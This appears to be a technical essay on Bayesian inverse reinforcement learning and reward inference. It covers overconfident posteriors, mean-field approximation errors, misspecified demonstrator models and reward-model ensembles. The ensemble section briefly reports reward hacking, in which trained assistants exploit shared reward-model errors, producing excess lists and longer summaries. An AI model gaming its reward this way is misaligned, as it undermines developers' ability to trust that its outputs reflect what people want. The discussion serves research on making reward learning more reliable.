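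Under a 2018 score from Brown and colleagues, the learner queries the starting state with the largest plausible regret. This can be the wrong point along a path. Suppose the first decision is worth plus or minus 2 and always leads to a second worth plus or minus 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the regret from the first state could be as high as 11, because it includes the consequences of the second decision. The learner therefore queries the first state, which lowers the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5. Querying the second state would have lowered it to 1.

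These are small constructed cases, and Brown's score did well in the actual experiments, roughly matching the new methods on an 8 × 8 grid. The score that selects unpredictable actions did much worse. It got stuck in the grid with the jail, where both information-based methods learned an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials. On the 8 × 8 grid, this score made little progress after about 50 queries because it kept returning to states where several actions were almost equally good.

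### Chosen questions under a wrong model

Choosing questions can make matters worse if the demonstrator model is wrong, because the learner uses that model to choose them. For example, the binary search from repeated IRL assumes that the person never errs. Suppose a state's true reward is 0.3, but on the first task the person slips and acts as if it were below 0. The search discards everything above 0 and never returns to it. Even if every later answer is correct, after ten tasks the range of possible rewards is 0.002 wide and sits just below 0. A learner that asked about a fixed set of values would have received contradictory answers and could have noticed the slip. Binary search also moves towards the point where the person is indifferent, where a Boltzmann chooser errs most often.

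Modelling the demonstrator as noisy doesn't solve the problem if the learner assumes the wrong form for the reward. Suppose a person's first unit of extra speed is worth 2 to them, the next two units are worth 0.5 each, and each unit of noise reduces the reward by 1.5. The learner wrongly assumes that the reward is linear. On everyday trips, the motorway is one unit faster and one unit noisier than the lane, so its reward is 0.5 higher. On long trips, it is three units faster and three units noisier, so its reward is 1.5 lower.

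Under the linear model, questions about long trips are more informative, as they were in the table above, and they remain so as the posterior narrows. A learner that maximises information gain will therefore ask only about long trips. Compare it with a learner that asks only about everyday trips, after 100 answers each:

| | Asks about everyday trips | Asks about long trips |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway chosen in the answers | 62% | 18% |
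| 95% interval for θ₁ − θ₂ | 0.09 to 0.89 | −0.67 to −0.33 |
| Predicted motorway choices on everyday trips | 62% | 38% |

The learner that chose its questions has an interval less than half as wide as the other learner's, but it will send the person down the wrong road every day. More questions of the same kind would only narrow the posterior further around the value that best fits long trips. The other learner would be wrong about long trips, predicting 82% where the truth is 18%, but its questions match the decisions it has to make.

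Under the linear model, both kinds of question measure the same quantity, so the learner has no reason to ask the less informative one. But it could discover that the model is wrong only by asking both. Twenty questions about everyday trips would produce about 12 motorway choices on average, while the learner predicts between 7 and 8. It would make sense to reserve part of the budget for questions drawn at random from the decisions the assistant will face, even though the model assigns them little value.

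## Narrowing produced by the calculation itself

With a normal prior and the Bradley–Terry model, the posterior is at least as narrow as the prior whatever the person answers, so an analyst can predict this before asking any questions.

Consider one comparison with feature difference x, in which the person picks the first option with probability p = σ(x·θ). The log-likelihood is ln p if they pick it and ln(1 − p) if they don't. The two answers pull the weights in opposite directions, because the slopes are (1 − p)x and −px. But the curvature is −p(1 − p)xxᵀ in both cases. Near the peak, the precision of the posterior (the inverse of its covariance) is therefore

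Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ + p₁(1 − p₁)x₁x₁ᵀ + p₂(1 − p₂)x₂x₂ᵀ + …

where Σ₀ is the covariance of the prior. No comparison can subtract from this sum. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the formula to decide which pairs of language-model outputs people should compare. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) proves that the curvature is independent of the answer for all generalised linear models, a class that includes Bradley–Terry with a linear reward. The answers affect the precision only by moving the peak, which changes each p.

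The formula is an approximation, but the posterior variance is guaranteed to be no larger than the prior variance in any direction. This follows from an inequality that Brascamp and Lieb proved in 1976, because the log posterior curves at least as sharply as the log prior at every θ.

This guarantee compares the posterior with the original prior, so a later round can still widen the distribution. Suppose the weight on speed has a prior standard deviation of 1. A person chooses twice between routes that differ by 10 units of speed and takes the faster one once, which lowers the standard deviation to about 0.18. The person then makes 100 choices between routes one unit apart and always takes the faster one, which raises it to about 0.30. New data reduce the entropy of a ranking only on average, although Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) write in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning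 with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* that they always do. If one essay has a 90% posterior probability of being better than another, and the other then wins, the ranking usually becomes less certain.

### A hundred coin flips

Suppose speed is the only feature, its weight has a prior variance of 1, and all 100 comparisons are between routes one unit apart in speed. If the answers split evenly, each comparison adds 1/4 to the precision, so the total is 1 + 25 = 26 and the standard deviation is 1/√26, or about 0.20. If 90 of the answers favour the faster route, the posterior peak moves to 1.99. At that weight, the modelled probability of choosing the faster route is p = 0.88, so each comparison adds only 0.106 and the standard deviation is 0.29.

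| Answers for the faster route | Peak of the posterior | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 70 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 90 | 1.99 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 0.49 |

So we know before asking the first question that the standard deviation will fall from 1 to between 0.20 and 0.49. It will fall furthest for someone who answers by flipping a coin. An auditor who ranked people by log-determinant would conclude that the coin-flipper's reward was the best identified.

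The coin-flip posterior does contain information. Its 95% interval for the weight is ±0.38, so under the model the person takes the faster route between 41% and 59% of the time. If they choose by the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, we have learned that they don't care much about speed. The posterior from the 90–10 split is wider, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.6, but it is enough to decide which route to recommend.

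The coin-flip posterior can't show that the answers came from a reward at all. Two people sharing an account would produce the same posterior if one always took the faster route and the other always took the slower one. If the person's real β is 0, every weight fits the answers equally well, and the interval is narrow only because the analyst chose β = 1.

A moderate amount of randomness in the answers can even make a posterior narrower. If someone who would choose the faster route 88% of the time flips a coin for 30% of their answers, they choose it only 77% of the time, and each comparison then adds 0.18 to the precision instead of 0.11. The data may still be useful for some purposes. In simulations with moderate noise, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the outcomes with random choices and found little effect on the accuracy of the resulting rankings. But a ranking requires only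 the order of the items, while the sizes of the weights matter when an assistant makes trade-offs.

Exam researchers have met this problem in practice. In comparative judgement, teachers repeatedly pick the better of two essays, and software turns their choices into a scale. Quality is usually measured by scale separation reliability, which *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* describes as the proportion of "true" variance in the estimated scale values. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports that simulations had shown this figure to be substantially inflated when software picks the pairs adaptively. RM Compare, which sells such software, says in *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that Bramley's 2015 simulations produced inflated values even from random data. *Parameter estimation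 methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that these concerns led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and the largest platform to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme.

### One batch or five rounds

When the updates are exact, splitting the data into rounds can't tighten the posterior. For two rounds of data D₁ and D₂,

p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | θ) × p(D₁ | θ) × p(θ)

and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. The 100 answers with a 90–10 split give a standard deviation of 0.29 whether they arrive together or in five rounds of 20. A plot of the five rounds would show a steady decline, but only because each point includes more of the same data than the last.

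Letting the learner choose its questions doesn't change this. Its choice depends on earlier answers, which we already have, so the choice multiplies the probability of every reward by the same factor. Letting the learner choose does complicate proofs about the long run, because the comparisons are no longer independent. Jayasinghe and colleagues recover a convergence guarantee by having the learner sometimes pick a pair at random.

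If five rounds produce a tighter posterior than a single batch, either the data were different or the updates weren't exact. One easy mistake is to count old answers again. A pipeline that reused the same 100 coin-flip answers in all five rounds would reach a precision of 1 + 5 × 25 = 126 and a standard deviation of 0.09, less than half the correct value.

### Ignoring correlations

Exact posteriors usually require too much computation for large problems. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, where "closest" usually means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the posterior. The mean-field version, which Bou and colleagues use in their audit, treats all the weights as independent.

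For a normal posterior with covariance Σ, mean-field inference gets the means right and gives weight k the variance 1/(Σ⁻¹)ₖₖ (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, 2026). This is the weight's conditional variance, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew all the other weights (*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, 2024). It equals the true marginal variance only if the weight is uncorrelated with the others (*Beyond prediction*, 2015).

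After 200 near-even choices between the bypass and the old road, the precision matrix is [51 50; 50 51], so the mean-field variance of each weight is 1/51. That would be the correct variance for the weight on speed if we knew the weight on quiet, but these choices give information only about the sum of the two weights.

| | Bypass or old road, exact | Bypass or old road, mean-field | Half the choices on motorway or lane, exact |
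|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 0.505 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Variance with both weights rising together | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Variance with one rising as the other falls | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Log-determinant | −4.6 | −7.9 | −7.9 |

The last two columns are identical. Mean-field inference on choices that identify only the sum of the weights gives exactly the same covariance as the mixed design, which identifies both weights, so you cannot tell from the approximate posterior which data produced it.

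Along the flat direction, the mean-field variance is too small by a factor of 51. *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (2023) proposes measuring how badly an approximation understates uncertainty by the smallest ratio of approximate to true variance over all directions, which here is 1/51. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) notes that the problem grows with the correlation between the weights. This correlation is strong when the data identify the weights only in combination.

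In the other direction, where both weights rise together, the mean-field variance is too large, at about twice the true one. Odgers and colleagues prove for linear regression that the ratios of approximate to true variance along the principal directions of the posterior always average 1. Here the ratios are 101/51 and 1/51. They also prove that, with equal prior variances, mean-field predictions are on average at least as uncertain as the exact ones for inputs like the training data. In their opening example, as in the bypass choices, the data lie on the line where both features are equal. An analyst who checked the mean-field posterior on held-out choices between the same two roads would therefore find its predictions slightly too uncertain, and could easily conclude that its narrow intervals were safe.

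With many features, the log-determinant can overstate how much has been learned by far more. Suppose a reward has 1,024 features and each weight has a prior variance of 1. Suppose also that all 200 near-even choices involve the same feature difference, which has length 1 and is spread equally over all the features. The exact log-determinant falls by 3.9, all of it along one direction. Mean-field inference lowers each weight's variance by less than 5%, but over 1,024 features these reductions lower the log-determinant by 49.

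*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) proves that the usual factorised approximation understates both the variance of each weight and the entropy. One that matched the true variance of 0.505 for each weight would instead show too little narrowing, with a log-determinant of −1.4. The remedy is to keep the correlations between weights. In an example from *To MCMC or not to MCMC*, an approximation with a full covariance matrix comes very close to the true posterior after 10,000 iterations. For 2,000 features, however, such an approximation requires about two million variances and covariances instead of 2,000 variances.

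### Discarding correlations after every round

Mean-field updates in rounds can also shift the posterior to the wrong place, because each round starts from a prior that has lost the correlations learned earlier. Return to the person with weights (2, −2). In one round, they choose 200 times between the bypass and the old road, and split evenly. In another, they choose 200 times between two roads that differ only by one unit of speed, and take the faster one 88% of the time. Fitting a normal distribution after each round gives these means, with standard deviations in brackets:

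| | Weight on speed | Weight on quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations kept, either order | 1.8 (0.20) | −1.8 (0.24) |
| Mean-field, speed-only round first | 1.8 (0.12) | −1.8 (0.14) |
| Mean-field, bypass round first | 0.8 (0.10) | 0.0 (0.14) |

The bypass round shows that the weights sum to about zero. If the analyst keeps that correlation, learning that the person likes speed implies that they dislike quiet. Discarding it leaves only two separate, overconfident estimates that put each weight near zero. Evidence from the second round that the speed weight is higher then has to overcome a prior that is far too narrow, and it doesn't change the quiet weight at all.

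The final posterior in the last row is narrow, but its estimate of each weight is more than ten posterior standard deviations from the truth. It also predicts that the person will take the bypass 68% of the time, while in the data the analyst has already seen, the person took it 50% of the time.

### Samplers that stay in one cluster

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods approximate the posterior with samples. A typical sampler makes a small random change to the current weights, then accepts or rejects the change so that, in the long run, the sampler visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A sampler that hasn't run long enough may have visited only part of the posterior.

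The normal prior and linear reward used so far give a posterior with a single peak. Suppose instead that we give probability 1/2 to each of the two tight priors described earlier, one on the weight for quiet and the other on the weight for speed. If the person takes the bypass 88% of the time over very many choices, the posterior splits into two equally probable clusters, near (1.98, 0.02) and (0.02, 1.98).

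Each weight has a standard deviation of almost 1 under the full posterior, but only 0.1 within a cluster. A sampler that moves in small steps has to pass near (1, 1) to get from one cluster to the other, and the density there is about 10⁻²¹ of its value at the peaks, so in practice it will never cross. Its samples will look stable but show only about a tenth of the real standard deviation, and whether the person seems to love speed or quiet will depend on where the sampler started. Even four samplers with random starting points would all land in the same cluster one time in eight.

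Mandyam and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the density to take longer steps and suits problems with many parameters. But the slope leads back towards the nearer peak, so the sampler can still get stuck in one cluster when clusters are widely separated.

### Ensembles that share their errors

Developers of language models often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but this can miss some of it. In the route example, each step of gradient descent on a choice between the bypass and the old road changes both weights by the same amount, so training never changes the difference between them. If all the reward models start from the same weights, they will agree perfectly about that difference, although no data support their agreement. Their disagreement about it will match the uncertainty in the exact posterior if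 their starting weights are instead drawn independently from the prior.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a similar pattern in real reward models. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, again with different seeds. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, and they overrated each other's top choices.

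The researchers then used ensembles of five reward models to select summaries, and a larger reward model to judge the results. Summaries selected by an ensemble whose members came from different pretraining runs beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and averaged 85.3% for single reward models.

Even separate pretraining runs didn't remove the shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness against an ensemble of reward models, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, versus about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The reward models all rewarded these habits, so the problem couldn't be detected from disagreement among them. They suggest that training moves outputs far from the preference data, to regions where all the reward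 models make the same extrapolation errors.

Disagreement between ensemble members can also overstate uncertainty. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't fix the overall level of their rewards, so two members can differ by an arbitrary amount. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a penalty that pulls these levels towards zero before a median or minimum across the ensemble made sense.

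Later work has mostly looked for ways to make ensemble members differ that need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews a comparison between ensembles that share a network except for a final linear layer and ensembles that use LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices inside the network. The LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model. This fits the pattern in Eisenstein's results, but members that share a pretrained network can still share its mistakes.

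### Bayesian IRL methods that keep more uncertainty

AVRIL, a variational IRL method (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), shows how far an approximation can narrow a posterior. It learns a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the Q-values, and a soft penalty ties the two together. According to Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, this greatly reduces the variance, because the rewards have to be consistent with one policy when many are still plausible. The strength of the penalty also controls the width of the posterior. A penalty that is too weak returns the posterior to the prior, and one that is too strong collapses it towards a point.

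Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL) learns a joint distribution over the Q-values, including their correlations, and derives the rewards from it. The correlations matter because behaviour reveals only the differences between the Q-values in a state.

They tested both methods on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five short demonstrations for each. Their reference was ValueWalk, an MCMC method that is accurate on small problems but scales poorly.

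| | True rewards inside the 90% intervals | Return of the policy that is best on average under the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. AVRIL scored below 0, even though the researchers had tuned its penalty on separate grids to match ValueWalk as closely as possible. A posterior that is too narrow is also a poor guide to which demonstrations to request. When each method chose its own, AVRIL stopped improving after 10 queries, while QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk.

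QVIRL is still an approximation, and it seems less accurate for unlikely rewards. When Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues optimised policies for the worst 10% of cases, the policies from QVIRL averaged 49.7 in those cases and the policies from ValueWalk averaged 62.1. The simulated experts in the grid tests also followed the Boltzmann model that the inference assumed, so the good coverage is evidence about the approximation but doesn't show how QVIRL would do with a demonstrator who chooses in some other way.

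## Narrowing onto the wrong reward

If the demonstrator model is wrong, the posterior can be wrong too, even with exact calculation and plentiful data. Suppose a route app offers a person the motorway or the country lane, and always shows the motorway on the left. The motorway's reward is 0.5 lower than the lane's, so with β = 1 the person would be expected to take it 38% of the time. But they tend to tap whatever is on the left, which adds 1 to that option's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The motorway's log-odds are therefore −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the person takes it 62% of the time.

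An analyst who doesn't know about the habit fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds equal the reward difference, motorway minus lane. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and answers that split as expected, the posterior develops like this:

| Choices | Peak of the posterior | Standard deviation | Probability that the lane has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 50% |
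| 100 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.065 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

The analyst becomes more certain of the wrong sign as the number of choices grows. The true difference of −0.5 is almost five posterior standard deviations from the peak after 100 choices, and 15 after 1,000.

Even if the motorway is on the left only 90% of the time, the posterior settles near 0.32, which has the wrong sign, when the analyst ignores position. The sign stays wrong until the motorway is on the left less than about 72% of the time. With an even split, the posterior settles near −0.39, which has the right sign but is a little too small in magnitude.

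When the motorway is always on the left, a reward difference of 0.5 reproduces the choice frequencies exactly, so the data don't conflict with the model. Statisticians usually call a model misspecified when none of its parameter values gives the real distribution of the data. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) also discusses "econometric" misspecification, where a model may fit perfectly but its parameter isn't the quantity the analyst wants to know. The left-side habit is of this second kind, and more data of the same sort can't reveal it.

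Some misspecification is probably unavoidable in practice when modelling human demonstrators, except perhaps in narrow domains, as Skalse and Abate (2022) argue in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models.

### Where the posterior settles

Let P* be the real distribution of choices and P_R the distribution that the demonstrator model gives for reward R. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

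K(P*, P_R) = E*[ln P*(choice) − ln P_R(choice)]

where E* averages over real choices. It measures how far the predictions of R fall short, in average log-probability, of the best possible predictions. The pseudo-true reward is the one with the smallest divergence. Each new choice lowers the log-odds of any other reward, relative to the pseudo-true one, by the gap between their divergences on average, and these losses add up without limit.

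In the left-side example, a reward difference of 0.5 has a divergence of 0, and the true difference of −0.5 has a divergence of 0.12. The prior gave both values equal density, but even this small gap in divergence makes the wrong value about 160,000 times as probable as the true one after 62 motorway choices in 100.

In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) cite work on misspecified Bayesian models going back to Berk (1966). They note that when the model is misspecified, the posterior gathers around a value that generally has no real-life interpretation, though some features of it may be right.

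The pseudo-true reward also depends on which questions the analyst asks. Take the person from the earlier example whose first unit of extra speed is worth more than the next two. They choose the motorway on 62% of everyday trips and 18% of long ones, and no linear reward gives both figures. Where the posterior settles depends on the mix of trips:

| Everyday trips among the questions | Pseudo-true value of θ₁ − θ₂ | Predicted motorway choices, everyday trips | Predicted motorway choices, long trips |
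|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 62% | 82% |
| 90% | 0.03 | 51% | 52% |
| 50% | −0.36 | 41% | 25% |
| None | −0.50 | 38% | 18% |

The person is the same in every row, but two analysts who ask different mixes of questions will each end up with a very narrow posterior, and the two posteriors won't overlap. The 90% row is perhaps the worst for an assistant, because one long trip in ten is enough to make its predictions nearly useless for both kinds of trip.

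The speed of convergence doesn't show whether the reward is wrong either. For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that their 1/n bound on the squared error also holds under misspecification. The error is then measured from the best-fitting reward, so the estimate can approach a wrong reward as fast as it would approach the right one.

### A width that doesn't match the error

Under a correct model and standard conditions, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that the posterior approaches a normal distribution with the right width as data accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the theorem to misspecified models in 2012. In that setting the posterior still approaches a normal distribution, but its width is not guaranteed to be right.

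Two matrices matter. H is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the pseudo-true reward, and G is the covariance, from one observation to the next, of the log-likelihood's slope there. With n observations,

posterior covariance ≈ H⁻¹ / n

real sampling covariance of the peak ≈ H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance. The two expressions agree if the model is right, because G then equals H, but they generally differ if it is wrong. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) points out that when the model is wrong, a credible set may contain its target more or less often than its stated probability.

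A posterior can be too narrow even when its centre is right. Suppose a second person prefers the motorway by 0.5 and has no left-side habit. They choose a route on Monday and repeat it until Friday. An analyst logs 1,000 trips over 200 weeks and treats them as independent, as the usual likelihood does. Taking a week as one observation, H is 5 × 0.235 and G is 25 × 0.235. The posterior standard deviation is 0.065, but the actual sampling error is 0.146 because the person made only 200 decisions. The 95% interval contains the true reward difference about 62% of the time.

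The posterior variance can also be larger than the real sampling variance. In the half-and-half row of the table above, it is about 17% larger if the analyst draws the trips at random.

Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews the conditions behind these results. The best-fitting (pseudo-true) parameter must be unique, and H and G must be finite and positive definite around it. A flat direction violates both requirements. She also reports simulations in which the posterior misses the pseudo-true parameter altogether, because a mixture of several parameter values predicts better than any single one.

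One common repair raises the likelihood to a power η below 1, called the learning rate, so that each observation counts for less. With η = 1/5, the analyst of the Monday-to-Friday driver would get the right posterior width. In practice η has to be chosen from the data. Wu and Martin compared four ways to do this in simulated linear and binary regressions. The method that tunes η to the stated coverage came closest to achieving it, but in some of their examples the misspecification was too severe for any of the four. Frazier and colleagues instead replace the likelihood with one built from its slope, which corrects the width without a learning rate.

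These repairs are designed to give correct coverage of the pseudo-true value. For the person with the left-side habit, setting η = 1/5 would make the posterior peak at 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.14 after 1,000 choices. The analyst would be less certain, but still over 99.9% sure of the wrong sign.

### When the pseudo-true reward is worth knowing

The pseudo-true reward is enough for some purposes, such as forecasting traffic in the app while its layout stays the same. In that case, a reward difference of 0.5 predicts the person's choices perfectly. Skalse and Abate likewise distinguish imitating a demonstrator, where a wrong reward may do no harm, from finding out what the demonstrator wants.

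Andrews and colleagues study the second purpose. They ask when a Bayesian who knows the exact distribution of the data, and admits that the model may be wrong, would put all their probability on the pseudo-true value. They measure fit by squared distance, and one of their examples is a logit model, so their results carry over to the linear route model.

The person's log-odds for the motorway are 0.5 on everyday trips and −1.5 on long ones. Under a linear reward, the second number should be three times the first. With equal weight on both kinds of trip, the best fit is θ₁ − θ₂ = −0.4, which leaves errors of 0.9 on everyday trips and −0.3 on long ones.

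Andrews and colleagues show that the posterior concentrates on this compromise if the prior assumes vanishingly small misspecification and gives large errors extremely low probability. Such a prior is hard to defend once the data have shown an error of 0.9. The result is also fragile, because the posterior ends up following any fixed prior that allows errors of every size if that prior is mixed in, with however little weight.

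Heavier tails have a similar effect. Suppose the prior on the errors is a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose scale again shrinks towards zero. By their formula, with a flat prior on θ₁ − θ₂, the limiting 95% interval runs from about −0.82 to 0.02, whereas an ordinary posterior would by then have shrunk to a point at −0.4. On a trip two units faster and noisier, which nobody has observed yet, this person's real log-odds are −0.5, or −0.25 per unit. Only the wide interval contains this value.

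They also construct intervals that are centred on the pseudo-true value, widen as the model's fit worsens, and have correct coverage on average over the class of priors studied. However, the extra width comes entirely from visible misfit. For the person whose app always shows the motorway on the left, the misfit is zero, so the method does not widen the interval.

### Certainty about one of two wrong rewards

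A posterior can become certain of one of two rewards even when both are equally wrong. Suppose the analyst considers only two possibilities, that the person prefers the motorway by 1 or the lane by 1, and gives each a probability of 1/2. In fact, the person has no preference and chooses at random.

Each motorway choice multiplies the odds of the first reward by e, and each lane choice divides them by e. The log-odds are therefore the number of motorway choices minus the number of lane choices. This difference averages zero, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of choices. After 100 choices, there is a 62% chance that the posterior gives one of the two rewards more than 99% probability, and luck determines which one. That chance rises to 87% after 1,000 choices and 96% after 10,000.

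A second analyst who repeated the study could easily become certain of the opposite. Allowing every reward difference between −1 and 1 would solve the problem here, because the posterior would settle at 0. But analysts often have to compare a few explanations, such as "cares only about speed" and "cares only about scenery", with nothing in between.

### Options that the person didn't have

The likelihood of a choice depends on the alternatives, so the analyst has to know what they were. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite a study by Freedman, Shah and Dragan that built on the framework of Jeon and colleagues to examine wrong assumptions about the available options. According to Skalse and Abate, the study found that such mistakes can sometimes be catastrophic.

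For example, suppose a lane, a bypass and a motorway have speeds of 0, 1 and 2, and the person's true weight on speed is 1. Roadworks have closed the motorway, so the person chooses between the other two and takes the bypass 73% of the time. The analyst doesn't know the motorway is closed.

For a Boltzmann model with a linear reward, the pseudo-true weight reproduces the average features of the choices. The average speed here is 0.73. A person who didn't care about speed would choose equally among the three roads and average 1, so the analyst concludes that the person being observed dislikes speed. The pseudo-true weight is −0.41, and after 100 choices the posterior standard deviation is about 0.13.

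A stronger preference for speed wouldn't correct the sign. Even a person who always took the bypass would average only 1, which the analyst would read as indifference.

The opposite mistake is much less harmful under the Boltzmann model. If the analyst leaves out a road the person could have taken, and discards the trips on which they took it, the relative odds of the remaining roads stay the same.

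### Pooled people

Developers often fit a single reward model to comparisons from many people. Suppose 80% of these people prefer the motorway by 1 unit of reward, and the other 20% prefer the lane by 6, perhaps because they live beside the motorway. If units are comparable between people, the average reward of the motorway minus that of the lane is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, so the lane is better on average.

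The pooled answers favour the motorway 58.5% of the time. After 1,000 answers, the posterior settles near 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.064. No one in the population has a reward difference close to 0.34, and the population average is negative.

Choice probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Someone who prefers the lane by 6 chooses it 99.8% of the time, so their answers would hardly change if their preference were ten times stronger. The pooled fit therefore greatly underweights strong preferences. When every pair of options comes up equally often, the fit ranks options by the share of comparisons they win, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This is a respectable way to aggregate votes, but it won't give a developer the average reward.

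The hidden difference can also be within one person, who may be in a hurry on weekday mornings and want scenery at the weekend. If the record doesn't include the day, the posterior narrows around a blend of these preferences that may be wrong for both weekdays and weekends.

### Which errors a demonstrator model tolerates

Some errors in the demonstrator model are harmless, and Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which ones in the limit of unlimited data. In their setup, g is the real mapping from reward to behaviour and f is the mapping the analyst assumes. The analyst sees g(R*), the behaviour produced by the true reward R*, and finds a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R*). The error is harmless if, for every R*, every such R′ is equivalent to R* for the purpose at hand.

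They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires R′ and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the optimal policies have to be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
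| Entropy-regularised | A wrong entropy weight, and some others without a simple description | A wrong entropy weight |
| Never errs | None | None |

The weaker standard for the Boltzmann model is encouraging because the analyst doesn't have to know the exact form of people's mistakes. With a left-side habit of +0.3, the person would still choose the lane, the better option, most often, so the inferred reward would still favour it. The habit of +1 makes the worse option the more common choice, so the guarantee no longer applies.

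It also requires that some reward can reproduce the behaviour under the assumed model. The linear route model fails this condition when the person's liking for speed isn't linear.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found the first result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

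In the town and coast example, suppose the person has the coast reward from before (2 for a day at the coast, −1 for a day of travel, 0 for a day in town) but is very impatient, with a discount factor of 0.2. With β = 1, they set out from town only 38% of the time, and once at the coast they stay 97% of the time. An analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and correctly takes a day of travel to be worth −1. Under those assumptions, the only reward that fits the person's behavior gives 0.92 for a day in town and 1.08 for a day at the coast.

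The analyst has mistaken the person's impatience for near-indifference to the sea. If an assistant then plans for the person with a discount factor of 0.9, it will leave them in town, even though setting out is better by 1.7 under their real reward.

These theorems require the inferred reward to be exactly equivalent to the true one, so they don't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a badly wrong one. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper instead measures the distance between the two rewards. A model is ε-robust to a misspecification if, among other conditions, the inferred reward is always within STARC distance ε of the true one. They conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function".

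In the left-side setting, a person chooses the motorway 50.25% of the time if the reward difference is 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is −0.01. A habit that shifts the frequency by half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred reward. These two rewards are opposites, so the STARC distance between them is the greatest possible. The person would lose very little from the reversal, because they hardly care which road they take. But STARC divides out the size of a reward, so the distance is the same as it would be between opposite rewards with a lot at stake.

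In an earlier study, Hong and colleagues (2022) used the ordinary distance between rewards, which counts differences in scale. According to Skalse and Abate, they assume that a single reward fits the data best, and many of their results also require "strong log-concavity", a minimum curvature in every direction. Skalse and Abate criticise both assumptions and note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether the second usually holds.

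The condition is easy to understand, though. If the log-likelihood curves sharply in every direction, a small error in the model can move the peak only a short way. In a direction that is nearly flat, the same error can move it very far. Suppose a person's true weights on speed and quiet are (1, −1), and that they answer two kinds of question. In the first, they choose between the bypass and the old road, where the log-odds are 0. In the second, an unmodelled habit lowers the log-odds of the faster road by 0.2. The result depends on what the second question is:

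| Faster road in the second question | True log-odds | Log-odds with the habit | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit faster, 0.9 units quieter | 0.1 | −0.1 | (−1, 1) |
| 1 unit faster, 1 unit noisier | 2 | 1.8 | (0.9, −0.9) |

In the first row, the habit lowers the frequency of a choice from 52.5% to 47.5%, which reverses the signs of both weights. In the second row, the same habit changes each weight by a tenth. The two kinds of question in the first row are so alike that the analyst would need about 300,000 answers to reduce the standard deviation in the least-known direction to 0.1. By then sampling noise would be small, but the weights would still have the wrong signs.

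### Inferring the biases as well

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't determine both a person's biases and their reward, even with a preference for simple explanations. If they are right, inferring the two together, instead of assuming a demonstrator model, won't identify the reward from behaviour alone.

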